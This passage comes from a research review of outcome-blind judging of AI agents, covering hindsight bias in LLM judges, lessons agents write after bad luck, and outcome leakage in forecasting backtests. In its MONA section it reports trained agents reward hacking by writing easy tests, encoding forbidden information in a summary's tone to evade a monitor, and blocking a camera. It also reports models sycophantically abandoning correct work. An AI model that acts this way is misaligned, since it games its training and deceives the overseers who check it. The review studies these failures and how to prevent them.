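The models were less reliable when they had to do the blinding themselves. When they were told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, they used the tool in 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the questions it sent, and Qwen did so in 65% to 78%. A developer who wants a blinded judgment of an agent's decision should therefore have someone other than the judge remove the result.

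The developer should also use the blinded copy's verdict directly, because giving the final decision to a model that has seen the hidden fact brings back some of the bias. In the experiment on disputes, GPT-4.1 accepted its blinded copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user, but only 76% when it didn't.

We can only infer that the same would hold for outcomes. A lender has no legitimate reason to consider race or gender when judging a loan, but a bad result can be weak evidence of a bad decision. A model may therefore have more trouble judging how much to correct for a result.

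When an agent sees information also seems to matter. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) had agents write down their main claims, evidence and confidence before they read a user's complaint. In one set of code reviews, mistaken complaints led Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to abandon correct work 28% of the time, and Gemini 4.0 Argon 9% of the time. Both rates fell to zero when the agents wrote the record first. Writing the same record after reading the complaint gave very little of this benefit, and telling agents to stand firm made them reject valid corrections too. Like an outcome, a complaint can make earlier evidence look weaker than it was, although it isn't a true outcome.

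The instruction to check each step may have helped Mohammadi's judge so much because it directed the model to something in the text that it might otherwise have skipped. An instruction to ignore something is much harder to follow, because the model has to undo the effect of text it has already read. Directing a model's attention doesn't always work, since Advani's checklist left the judges' average score unchanged. That checklist contained general questions, such as whether the tool results indicated success, while Mohammadi's judge had an exact procedure to follow.

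### Lessons that agents write after bad luck

Some agents judge their own past decisions. After each run they write a short lesson, which they read before a similar task. If an agent makes a good choice but has bad luck, it may write a lesson that leads it to choose worse next time.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested this with 11 models and 256 invented situations. In each, an agent had a routine task and two tools, and a log recorded how each tool had performed over its last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In the main test, a scripted agent chose the better tool, and the researcher decided whether the tool worked or failed. A model read this run and wrote a lesson. A fresh copy of the same model then saw the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

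If a tool has worked in 216 of 240 runs, another failure lowers its success rate only from 90% to 89.6%, so it should hardly matter. Yet after a chance failure of the better tool, the models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs when they read the lesson, but in only 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. In both cases they saw the same log and knew about the same failure.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because a recent failure could mean that the tool has just broken. In half of the situations, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, which rules this out. The lesson's estimated effect was 4.2 percentage points in those situations and 18.1 points in the rest.

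The effect may also come partly from misapplied advice. When writing a lesson after a failure, the model was instructed to include ways to recover. Nakayashiki took these instructions from an existing system, ReasoningBank. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson recommended switching tools after an error during a run, and the next copy took this as a reason to start with the other tool. The model that wrote the lesson may have thought the original choice was sound.

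Nakayashiki tested two remedies. One added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the result, and not to treat a single outcome as proof that the decision was right or wrong. This lowered the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The other replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single instruction for both, and let the model say that nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. Because this remedy combined two changes, the experiment can't show which one helped.

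The models vary widely around these averages. The table gives the rate of worse choices after a chance failure for three of the six models with a clear effect.

| Model | Original instructions | Decision-quality note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |

With the original instructions, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed. Opus wrote in one lesson that about one run in eight would fail anyway, so the failure didn't show that the choice was wrong. The models were also little affected when the scripted agent chose the worse tool and it happened to work. They chose that tool in 0.4% of the next runs, compared with 0.3% after an irrelevant note.

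Nakayashiki's study plan calls the single instruction "outcome-blind" because its wording is the same after a success and a failure. But the model read the result before writing the lesson, so the instruction was better but the model was not blinded. The experiment had no version in which the model wrote its lesson from a run with the result removed, so it did not directly compare the single instruction with blinding.

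### Whether hiding the true result changes a judge's ratings

To test outcome-blind judging of agents, researchers could show a judge the same run with a good result, a bad result or no result, and ask how sound the agent's decision was. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of hiding the result from judges. It assessed the decisions that medical AI systems made partway through a case, and found that scoring them against the patient's final diagnosis credited some that were not defensible on the information available at the time. This shows that the choice of standard matters, but the study did not compare judges who knew the diagnosis with judges who didn't.

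Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, include a test for "fallacy oversight", where a judge ignores an error in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final answer is correct. They take two answers to a question, add an error to the reasoning in the better one, and see whether the judge now prefers the other. The judge can see both final answers, so the test can't show how the judge would rate the reasoning without them.

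Some evidence suggests that outcomes affect how language models judge people. Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues that repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in language models than in people. By contrast, the simulated survey respondents in Toubia's study rated the heart operation about the same whether the patient lived or died. These findings come from different models and tasks, so they can't settle how a judge would treat an agent's decision.

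Nakayashiki's materials could easily provide a direct test. Each of the 256 situations has a good choice and a bad one, and each choice has a version that succeeds and one that fails. Cutting the run just before the result would add a third version with no outcome, giving 1,536 runs for a judge to rate. A fresh copy of the model could rate each run, so it wouldn't remember its earlier answers as Baron and Hershey's students did. Where the log records that failures are independent, a lower rating after a failure would be outcome bias.

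Such a test would cover only one choice between two tools. Real agents make dozens of choices in a run, and the result of each becomes part of the input to the next.

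## Language-model judges that score plans and steps before the consequences

A developer who wants an outcome-blind judgment of one step in a long run can cut the record just after the agent takes that step. The judge still sees the results of earlier steps, because the agent knew them when it acted, but nothing that came later. This is stricter than removing the closing message from a finished run. Judging a plan before anyone carries it out, as reviewers do in Stage 1 of a registered report, is stricter still because there is no result to hide.

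Judging early can also prevent mistakes, for example when a judge objects to a refund before the agent issues it. But the judge has to predict what a step will lead to, and some judges do this badly.

### Judging each step on what the agent knew

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had language models look for errors in runs by customer-service and data-analysis agents. For each step, the judge received the list of available tools, the conversation so far, and the agent's latest message or tool call. It did not see later steps or its own verdicts on earlier ones. The researchers prompted it to report any error, including unnecessary steps. If the agent had promised to do something, the judge was to assume that it would do so next, unless the run was ending.

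Three experienced data scientists then checked the steps that the judges had flagged.

| Judge | Steps flagged | Step did contain an error | Judge also explained it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |

More reasoning greatly reduced GPT-OSS's false alarms. But the data scientists didn't look for errors that the judges had missed, so a judge could do well in this table by flagging only obvious mistakes.

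The data scientists also read the whole run, including what happened after the flagged step. This makes sense for checking factual errors, such as a wrong order number. But if the judge criticised a reasonable choice, a checker who knew that the run later failed might be more likely to agree with the criticism. Asking other checkers to assess the same criticisms from the shortened runs would show how much knowing the outcome affects their assessments.

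Pisupati and colleagues also used a judge to check each action of a customer-service agent during its work. If the judge found a problem, the agent got one retry. The agent did significantly better only when the judge's prompt included 20 criticisms that the data scientists had fully approved, and even then the gain was small.

### What judges gain from seeing the rest of the run

The main evidence against blinding judges of single steps comes from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household in which an agent types commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. If the agent reaches the table with a cold mug, putting it down looks like progress, but the agent needs to go to the microwave first.

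Six models judged, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether particular actions had helped to achieve the goal. They saw either the whole run or only the part up to the action. The researchers masked any labels that indicated success but left in the last observation, so a judge could often work out how the run had ended.

In one test, the judges scored the first action an agent took from a position like the one with the cold mug. JEV, a commercial model built to make quick choices and ratings, gave these actions an average of 0.41 when it saw only the run so far and 0.59 when it saw the whole run. The other five models also scored them higher when they saw the whole run.

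This rise doesn't prove that the judges became more accurate. All the runs in this test succeeded, so outcome bias would also have raised the scores. Liu and colleagues recognised that seeing the whole run might make a judge score every action highly, and checked for this in 462 other runs. JEV scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions in the same run that changed nothing, so it wasn't simply scoring every action in a successful run highly. But JEV saw the whole run every time, so this check can't show how much seeing the later events helped.

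In one run, for example, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it and put it back. The table gives some of JEV's scores.

| Action | Saw the run so far | Saw the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Look around again | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

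JEV's input included the requirement that the mug be hot from the start, so JEV shouldn't have needed the later heating step to score opening the microwave as useful. Seeing the later events made up for JEV's poor prediction, but those events contained nothing about the task that a competent agent couldn't have known already. Even with the whole run as input, JEV gave a score of 0.60 to putting the cold mug away, which was a wasted step.

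### Training an agent on the judge's scores

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their starting point was a standard method in which the agent attempts each task several times, and every action in a run gets credit according to how well that run turned out compared with the others. They added JEV's score for each action:

Credit for an action = outcome credit + 0.5 × (JEV's score − JEV's average score for that task)

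JEV judged either whether the action had helped or whether the task would succeed after it. The table gives the share of tasks the trained agents completed in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Added "Did it help?", run so far | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Added "Will the task succeed?", run so far | 79.0% | 67.7% |
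| Added "Did it help?", whole run | 82.9% | 71.4% |
| Added "Will the task succeed?", whole run | 69.3% | 68.3% |

Scores based on the run so far produced more than half of the best improvement in ALFWorld and at least two thirds of it in WebShop. Scores based on the whole run did better in both environments when JEV judged whether each action had helped. When JEV instead judged whether the task would succeed, whole-run scores did slightly better than run-so-far scores in WebShop but worse than outcomes alone in ALFWorld. In ALFWorld runs, these success scores were nearly the same for useful and useless actions, so they mostly repeated the outcome.

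The gap of about four percentage points between the best whole-run and best run-so-far results is uncertain. The researchers tested each trained agent three times but seem to have trained only one per setting, and training more agents might give a different gap. They also took the figures for training on outcomes alone from an earlier paper. All the agents still learned partly from outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of training on blind judgments alone.

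Later events are also unusually informative in a household simulator, where a sensible command almost always works. Suppose a useful action leads to visible progress 99% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. A judge who gives an action a 50% chance of being useful, and then sees progress, should raise that to 95% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95). In the earlier example, where good choices succeeded 70% of the time and poor ones 60%, one success raised the probability only to 54%.

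Nakayashiki's experiment, where several models drew the wrong lesson from bad luck, was much closer to the second case. A developer whose agent negotiates with customers or bids in auctions should be cautious about copying the whole-run design, because more of what the judge sees later will be due to luck.

Explaining in advance which steps depend on others might give a blind judge some of the same help. Liu and colleagues tried this with models choosing actions rather than judging them. A general reminder made little difference. A worked example about a mug raised the success rate of three of the six models by 11 to 17 percentage points, but did much less for the others and slightly lowered the rate for one of them.

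### Predicting which research idea will work

Research plans are a harder test of foresight than household tasks, because even experts often don't know whether an idea will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. A judge read a summary of each method with the results removed and predicted which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was published after the main model's training cutoff, so the model couldn't have the result in its training data.

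After training on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs of methods, and with help from a program that searched older papers, GPT-4.1 chose the better method 77% of the time. Without the training it scored about 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description may be too harsh, because they showed each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge chose the better method both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%.

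The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the trained system, but this difference of seven pairs could be due to chance. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each of those pairs compared a new idea with an existing method, so if most of the new ideas failed, a judge could also have been right more than half the time by always choosing the existing method.

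Later work has found a similar benefit from training. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of them picked the more successful idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. A blind judge's accuracy is limited by the descriptions it receives. When people checked the summaries in the test set, about 8% described the method incorrectly and another 4% left out something important. The researchers corrected or removed these, along with any summaries that still gave away results.

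More recent models seem able to predict some outcomes without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how 269 changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Each model was given the task, the current program and its score, and the proposed change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and the worst, Kimi K3, was right 69% of the time.

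These figures may overstate the models' skill, because the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. It is probably easier to predict whether a change will raise or lower the score in such a mixture than among changes that are all meant to help. The size of the effect was harder to predict. Opus's predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes in score, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and Kimi's had an R² of 0.13. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.02 to 0.81 across tasks.

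A developer can show a judge some of the results, rather than none or all of them. *Predictive Credit* (2026) mentions models that select experiments from plans and code, optionally with results from a pilot run.

### How ratings changed once researchers tried the ideas

Predictions about pairs of ideas have a clear right answer, but reviewers usually give ratings, which are harder to check. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, compared human experts' ratings of research ideas before and after other people carried them out. Researchers had written 19 of the ideas and a language model had written 24. Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers rated the papers without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the model.

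The table gives average scores out of ten.

| Criterion | Human ideas: before / after | AI ideas: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 / 4.90 | 5.78 / 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 / 4.48 | 5.65 / 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 / 4.78 | 6.00 / 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 / 3.97 | 5.38 / 3.41 |

Reviewers who saw only the ideas greatly overrated the AI ones. Within each group, their ratings were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These estimates are rough because there were so few ideas, and they don't rule out a moderate correlation.

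Some of the early reviewers scored ideas as if the experiments would succeed. Reviewers in the political science pilot made nearly the opposite mistake by concentrating on what a study would be worth if it found nothing. In both cases, the form could have included a question about the probability of success, followed by questions about the study's value if it succeeded and if it failed.

The later ratings aren't a perfect standard either. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell by about a point, although the researchers had not changed the core methods. Disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original, which would be outcome bias. But the later reviewers were different people and read full papers instead of proposals, so they may also have noticed similarities to earlier work that the first group missed.

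Seeing the experiments also helped reviewers find real weaknesses, such as missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Reviewers should have been able to see some of these in the plan. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the ideas had rarely discussed the details of the experiments. A more specific review form could have included questions about those details.

### Training on approval given in advance

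Developers can also train an agent on advance judgments instead of outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *MONA* because an agent that learns from outcomes may find ways to make them look better than they are, which is called reward hacking. Registered reports address a similar problem in research, where scientists may be tempted to make their results look better.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximise the reward for its current action plus the rewards it expects later:

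r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action the agent takes, r is the reward, E means the expected value, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

r_immediate(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

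The overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing its results. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only through steps that look sensible to the overseer. Training does not reward it for setting up a trick that works later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three simple tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

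In another task, an agent summarised a loan application and then used the summary to decide whether to approve it. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The agent with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but the MONA agent didn't. In a small grid game, ordinary training led an agent to block a camera so that it could score twice, and MONA prevented this too.

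The approval must not depend on what happens next. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the loans.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can learn only what the overseer can foresee. JEV gave opening the microwave a score of 0.20 without seeing the rest of the run, so using it as the overseer could teach an agent not to heat the mug. An overseer would also reject strong moves that look like mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood how good it was only after the game.

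They measured the effect of poor foresight in the grid game by adding random errors to ideal approval scores. As the errors grew, the agent completed the task less reliably unless it could also learn from rewards several steps ahead. If it could look too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate number of steps gave good results without cheating, but a developer with a real agent might not know what that number was.

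MONA also doesn't stop an agent from winning approval for a bad action with a persuasive argument. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 didn't need MONA. They meant it for more capable systems, whose plans people might not be able to evaluate.

### Checking a blind judge against many outcomes

A blind judge can't learn from the case it is judging that its standards are wrong. The reviewers who overrated the AI ideas couldn't find out until somebody ran the experiments. Someone therefore has to compare the judge's verdicts with outcomes across many cases, because a single outcome may be luck.

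The judge should record a probability of success for each plan before anyone carries it out. Suppose it gives 200 plans a 70% chance each. If that estimate is right, about 140 will succeed, and the number will usually fall between 127 and 153. If only 116 succeed, the judge is overconfident. With 20 plans, the expected number is 14 and the usual range is 10 to 18, so 12 successes would be little evidence of overconfidence. These ranges assume that the outcomes are independent. If the same broken payment service causes 50 runs to fail, they should count as little more than one failure.

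A judge can pass this check by giving every plan the average success rate, but those scores wouldn't help anyone choose between plans. The developer should also check whether plans with higher scores succeed more often, using AUROC or pairs like those Wen and colleagues collected.

To test whether a judge underestimates large changes, plans should be grouped by what the judge predicted, not by how they turned out. Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five of their models underestimated large changes, because when the actual change was two standard deviations, Opus predicted only about 1.2. But any forecaster with incomplete information will seem too cautious about the biggest successes, since some of them were surprises.

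Their figures can be used to look at it the other way round. They fitted a line to the predictions as a function of the results, and its slope for Opus was 0.61. The slope of the results as a function of the predictions is R² divided by that number:

0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too large. For Kimi K3 the figure is 0.13 / 0.21 ≈ 0.62, so its predictions were much too large.

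The developer also needs outcomes for some of the plans the judge rejected. Otherwise nobody will discover the good plans it turned down, just as nobody knows how many errors the judges in *Counsel* missed. The developer can carry out a random sample of the rejected plans that are safe to try.

A success rate still isn't the same as the quality of a decision. To check whether the judge recognises the better choice, the developer could choose at random between two acceptable options and see whether the one the judge scores higher succeeds more often. If the higher-scored options succeed 70% of the time and the alternatives 60%, the developer would need about 350 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

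The developer can then use the pooled results to retrain the judge or change its instructions, and test it on new cases. Wen and colleagues similarly trained their system on earlier results and tested it on later papers. But publication bias makes published papers a skewed source of outcomes.

New experiments avoid that bias but can take a lot of work. Si and colleagues needed about 4,400 hours of researchers' work to obtain 43 outcomes, too few to check a judge's probabilities with any precision. Simulators can produce thousands of outcomes with little work, but a judge that predicts well in a simulated kitchen may do badly elsewhere.

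If the agent can influence how success is measured, the developer also needs a separate measure that the agent can't influence, such as the extra programming tests in the MONA experiment. Without those tests, the agent that wrote easy tests for itself would have looked like the better programmer.

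## How outcomes leak through the blinding, and how to measure it

A reviewer may still be able to work out the outcome after it has been removed from the file. Outcome leakage is information that reveals the hidden outcome to the judge. It can come from the choice of cases, traces in the record, or something the judge already knew. In research, authors may also know their results when they write the plan that reviewers are meant to judge blind.

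Much of the best evidence comes from tests of language models as forecasters. Developers don't want to wait years to see whether a model predicts well, so they backtest it: they ask it about past events and try to keep the answers from it. Like blinded review, backtesting requires hiding an outcome that other people already know, although it doesn't involve judging a decision.

### When the choice of cases gives the outcome away

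If a hospital reviews only deaths, removing the death from each record does not hide the outcome. Outcomes can leak in the same way, though less obviously, in backtesting, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A developer in 2025 might choose this question because the answer is known. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can then work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

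Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer for this kind of reason. Questions that developers write from old news stories have a related flaw. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that beforehand, so a reader can guess from the question that the answer is yes.

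### Traces in the record

A long record may mean the patient had complications, and a defensive note may mean the doctor already knew about a complaint. A test ordered in the middle of the night suggests the patient got worse. In an agent's run, three identical tool calls in a row suggest the first two failed.

In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) measured how much such traces can reveal. Developers often test medical AI systems on cases rewritten from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. The hidden outcome in this study is the final diagnosis. Four language models tried to pick it from 50 groups of conditions for each of 1,053 emergency admissions to an American hospital.

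The models were right 25.4% of the time when they read the patient's earlier medical history and what staff recorded on arrival. This rose to 39.7% when they read a summary like those used in AI tests, and to 45.3% when they read the history section of the discharge summary. A repeat with 1,091 other patients found slightly smaller gaps.

Deleting the names of diagnoses made every version harder but barely changed the gaps between them. The remaining text still contained clues such as "melena" (black stools), which points to bleeding in the gut. Giving the diagnosis to the simulators that make up missing test results made their laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing. Developers usually worry more about these simulators than about clues in the text, because many simulators are given the diagnosis.

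Zhu and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on how much hindsight contributed, because patients may have told their doctors some of these details on arrival. The hospital's data can't rule this out, since they include no notes from that time about how the illness had developed.

In a clinical trial, side effects can reveal the treatment to an assessor. Suppose a new pain drug often causes a dry mouth and the placebo doesn't. An assessor who hears a patient complain of thirst can guess that the patient took the drug. The organisers can reduce this risk by having one person ask about side effects and another score the pain, but patients may still mention side effects to the person scoring their pain.

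### Outside knowledge

A reviewer may have read a preprint of the study, heard about the results from a colleague, or seen the patient's death in the news. The *Comparative Political Studies* pilot tried to prevent this by requiring researchers who had finished their studies to show that they hadn't circulated the results. A hospital can reduce the risk by sending its records to reviewers in another city. But reviewers can still search the web, and limiting a search to older pages is poor protection.

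In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for 393 forecasting questions whose answers were known, limiting results to pages from before each question opened. Google still returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55% of the 389 it could be tested on. For a question about North Korean missiles, one result was a 2016 article displayed beside a link to news of a December 2023 launch.

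Missing information can also reveal an outcome. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, one search result was a timeline of their conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

These leaks made a model look like a much better forecaster. El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On 93 questions whose answers Google had revealed, the model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks.

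Screening search results reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 1.37% of 10,000 screened results still contained a fact from after the permitted date. If these leaks were spread at random, a forecaster who read 100 screened results would see at least one about 75% of the time (1 − 0.9863^100 ≈ 0.75), although many of the leaked facts wouldn't settle the question.

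### What a language model already knows

A language model's judgments may reflect an outcome even if the model can't search for it, because its training data included reports of it. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for this data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the date doesn't guarantee the absence of later information. GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. They couldn't confirm that this was leakage, because newspapers in October had already discussed a meeting in November and the model might have guessed the day.

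A company's standing instructions to its model (the system prompt) can also contain facts from after the model's training cutoff. Claude's system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

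Checking for leakage by testing whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff can be misleading. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their stated cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by enough to look like leakage, probably because a model's general knowledge is more useful for predicting events soon after its cutoff than events a year later.

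That explanation assumes the stated cutoffs are right. If a model's training data ran later than its developer said, leakage could account for some of the differences. But the differences largely disappeared when Zhang and Stadie compared the models over the same period, which supports their explanation.

A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff is better evidence, because general knowledge should go out of date gradually. Zhang and Stadie found such a drop for GPT-5.5. Its advantage in Brier score over forecasts that older models had made in real time was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). A comparison with models from other companies gave a difference of 0.034, which could be due to chance. Three other leading models showed no significant drop at their cutoffs, though the test could have missed a small one.

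This newer work therefore gives some evidence that a model remembered outcomes from before its cutoff, but little evidence that models know outcomes from after it. GPT-5.5's drop came at about the cutoff date its developer had stated.

Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a model without any such memory would give a 40% chance to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

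Zhang and Stadie also created leakage deliberately. They trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. For the copy trained with outcomes, one document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is only a partial remedy. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. This closed 48% of the gap between their scores on events they could have read about in training and their scores on events they couldn't. The later events may have been harder to predict, but two models' scores on the same questions suggest that difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. On events from the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which had an earlier cutoff, scored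 0.204 (lower is better). Some of DeepSeek's advantage may have come from knowing more about the months before those events, which isn't leakage.

About 99% of the explanations from models specially trained to reason contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others. Developers who search a model's reasoning for later facts, as described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), will therefore miss some leaks.

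### Authors who have already seen their data

A registered report gives little protection if its authors have already analysed the data and written the plan to fit the results. Some journals accept only plans for data that don't exist yet, but that rules out research on census records, old surveys and hospital databases. PCI Registered Reports, the platform that reviews plans on behalf of partner journals, instead grades how much the authors already know about the data.

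| Level | What the authors know about the data for the planned analysis |
|---|---|
| 6 | The data don't exist yet |
| 5 | The data exist, and the authors can prove they haven't had access |
| 4 | The authors state that they haven't had access, but can't prove it |
| 3 | They have had access, but state that they haven't looked at any of the data |
| 2 | They have looked at some of the data, but state that they haven't seen the key variables |
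| 1 | They have seen key variables, but state that they haven't run the planned analysis |
| 0 | They know the results, so the study isn't eligible |

At Levels 1 and 2, authors usually have to take extra precautions, such as setting a stricter threshold for statistical significance, having someone analyse the data without knowing which group is which, or reporting results from many reasonable versions of the analysis. If a study uses several datasets, the lowest level applies to the whole paper. The platform publishes the level beside the abstract, and some journals require a higher level than the platform does.

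Levels 1 to 4 depend on the authors' honesty, because reviewers usually can't check whether someone has opened a file. The grades do make a false claim more explicit, and perhaps more embarrassing to be caught in.

The platform also uses some judgment. Under its guide, authors who start collecting data before acceptance may drop to Level 3 or below. But the platform gave Level 6 to a study of investigative interviews whose authors had started collecting data during the final round of review. This was reasonable because they made no further changes to the plan, so nothing they saw could have influenced it.

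### Asking judges to guess

The simplest way to check for leakage is to ask the judges what they think happened. Trial researchers do this with patients and assessors, who guess which treatment each patient received. They often summarise the guesses with Bang's blinding index, which they calculate separately for each group:

Bang's index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / total guesses

Suppose reviewers read the blinded records of 100 patients who died. They guess the outcome correctly for 60, incorrectly for 25, and say they are unsure about 15. The index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. An index of 0 means there were equal numbers of right and wrong guesses, 1 means every guess was right, and −1 means every guess was wrong.

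Researchers disagree about how high the index can be before it is a concern. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* uses a threshold of 0.2, while *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a chiropractic trial, uses 0.3. Both thresholds are only conventions. With 100 independent guesses, an index of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.52, so the true value could be below either threshold.

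The index for one group can also be misleading on its own. Suppose the same reviewers read the records of 100 patients who survived.

| What happened | Guessed death | Guessed survival | Unsure | Bang's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient died | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0.35 |
| Patient survived | 55 | 30 | 15 | −0.25 |

These reviewers guessed death for most patients, whether or not the patient had died, perhaps because they assumed that a hospital wouldn't review a case that went well. The records revealed little about the outcome. If the index had also been 0.35 for the survivors, the reviewers would have been able to tell them from the patients who died.

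An older measure, James's index, combines the groups into one number and counts "don't know" as successful blinding, as *A New Approach to Assess Blinding for Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment* explains. Using one number would hide the pattern in this table. Most trials don't measure the quality of their blinding, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*.

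Reviewers should rate the decision before they guess the outcome. Being asked to guess first may prompt them to look for clues they would otherwise have ignored, and their guess may then influence the rating.

### Training a classifier on the redacted text

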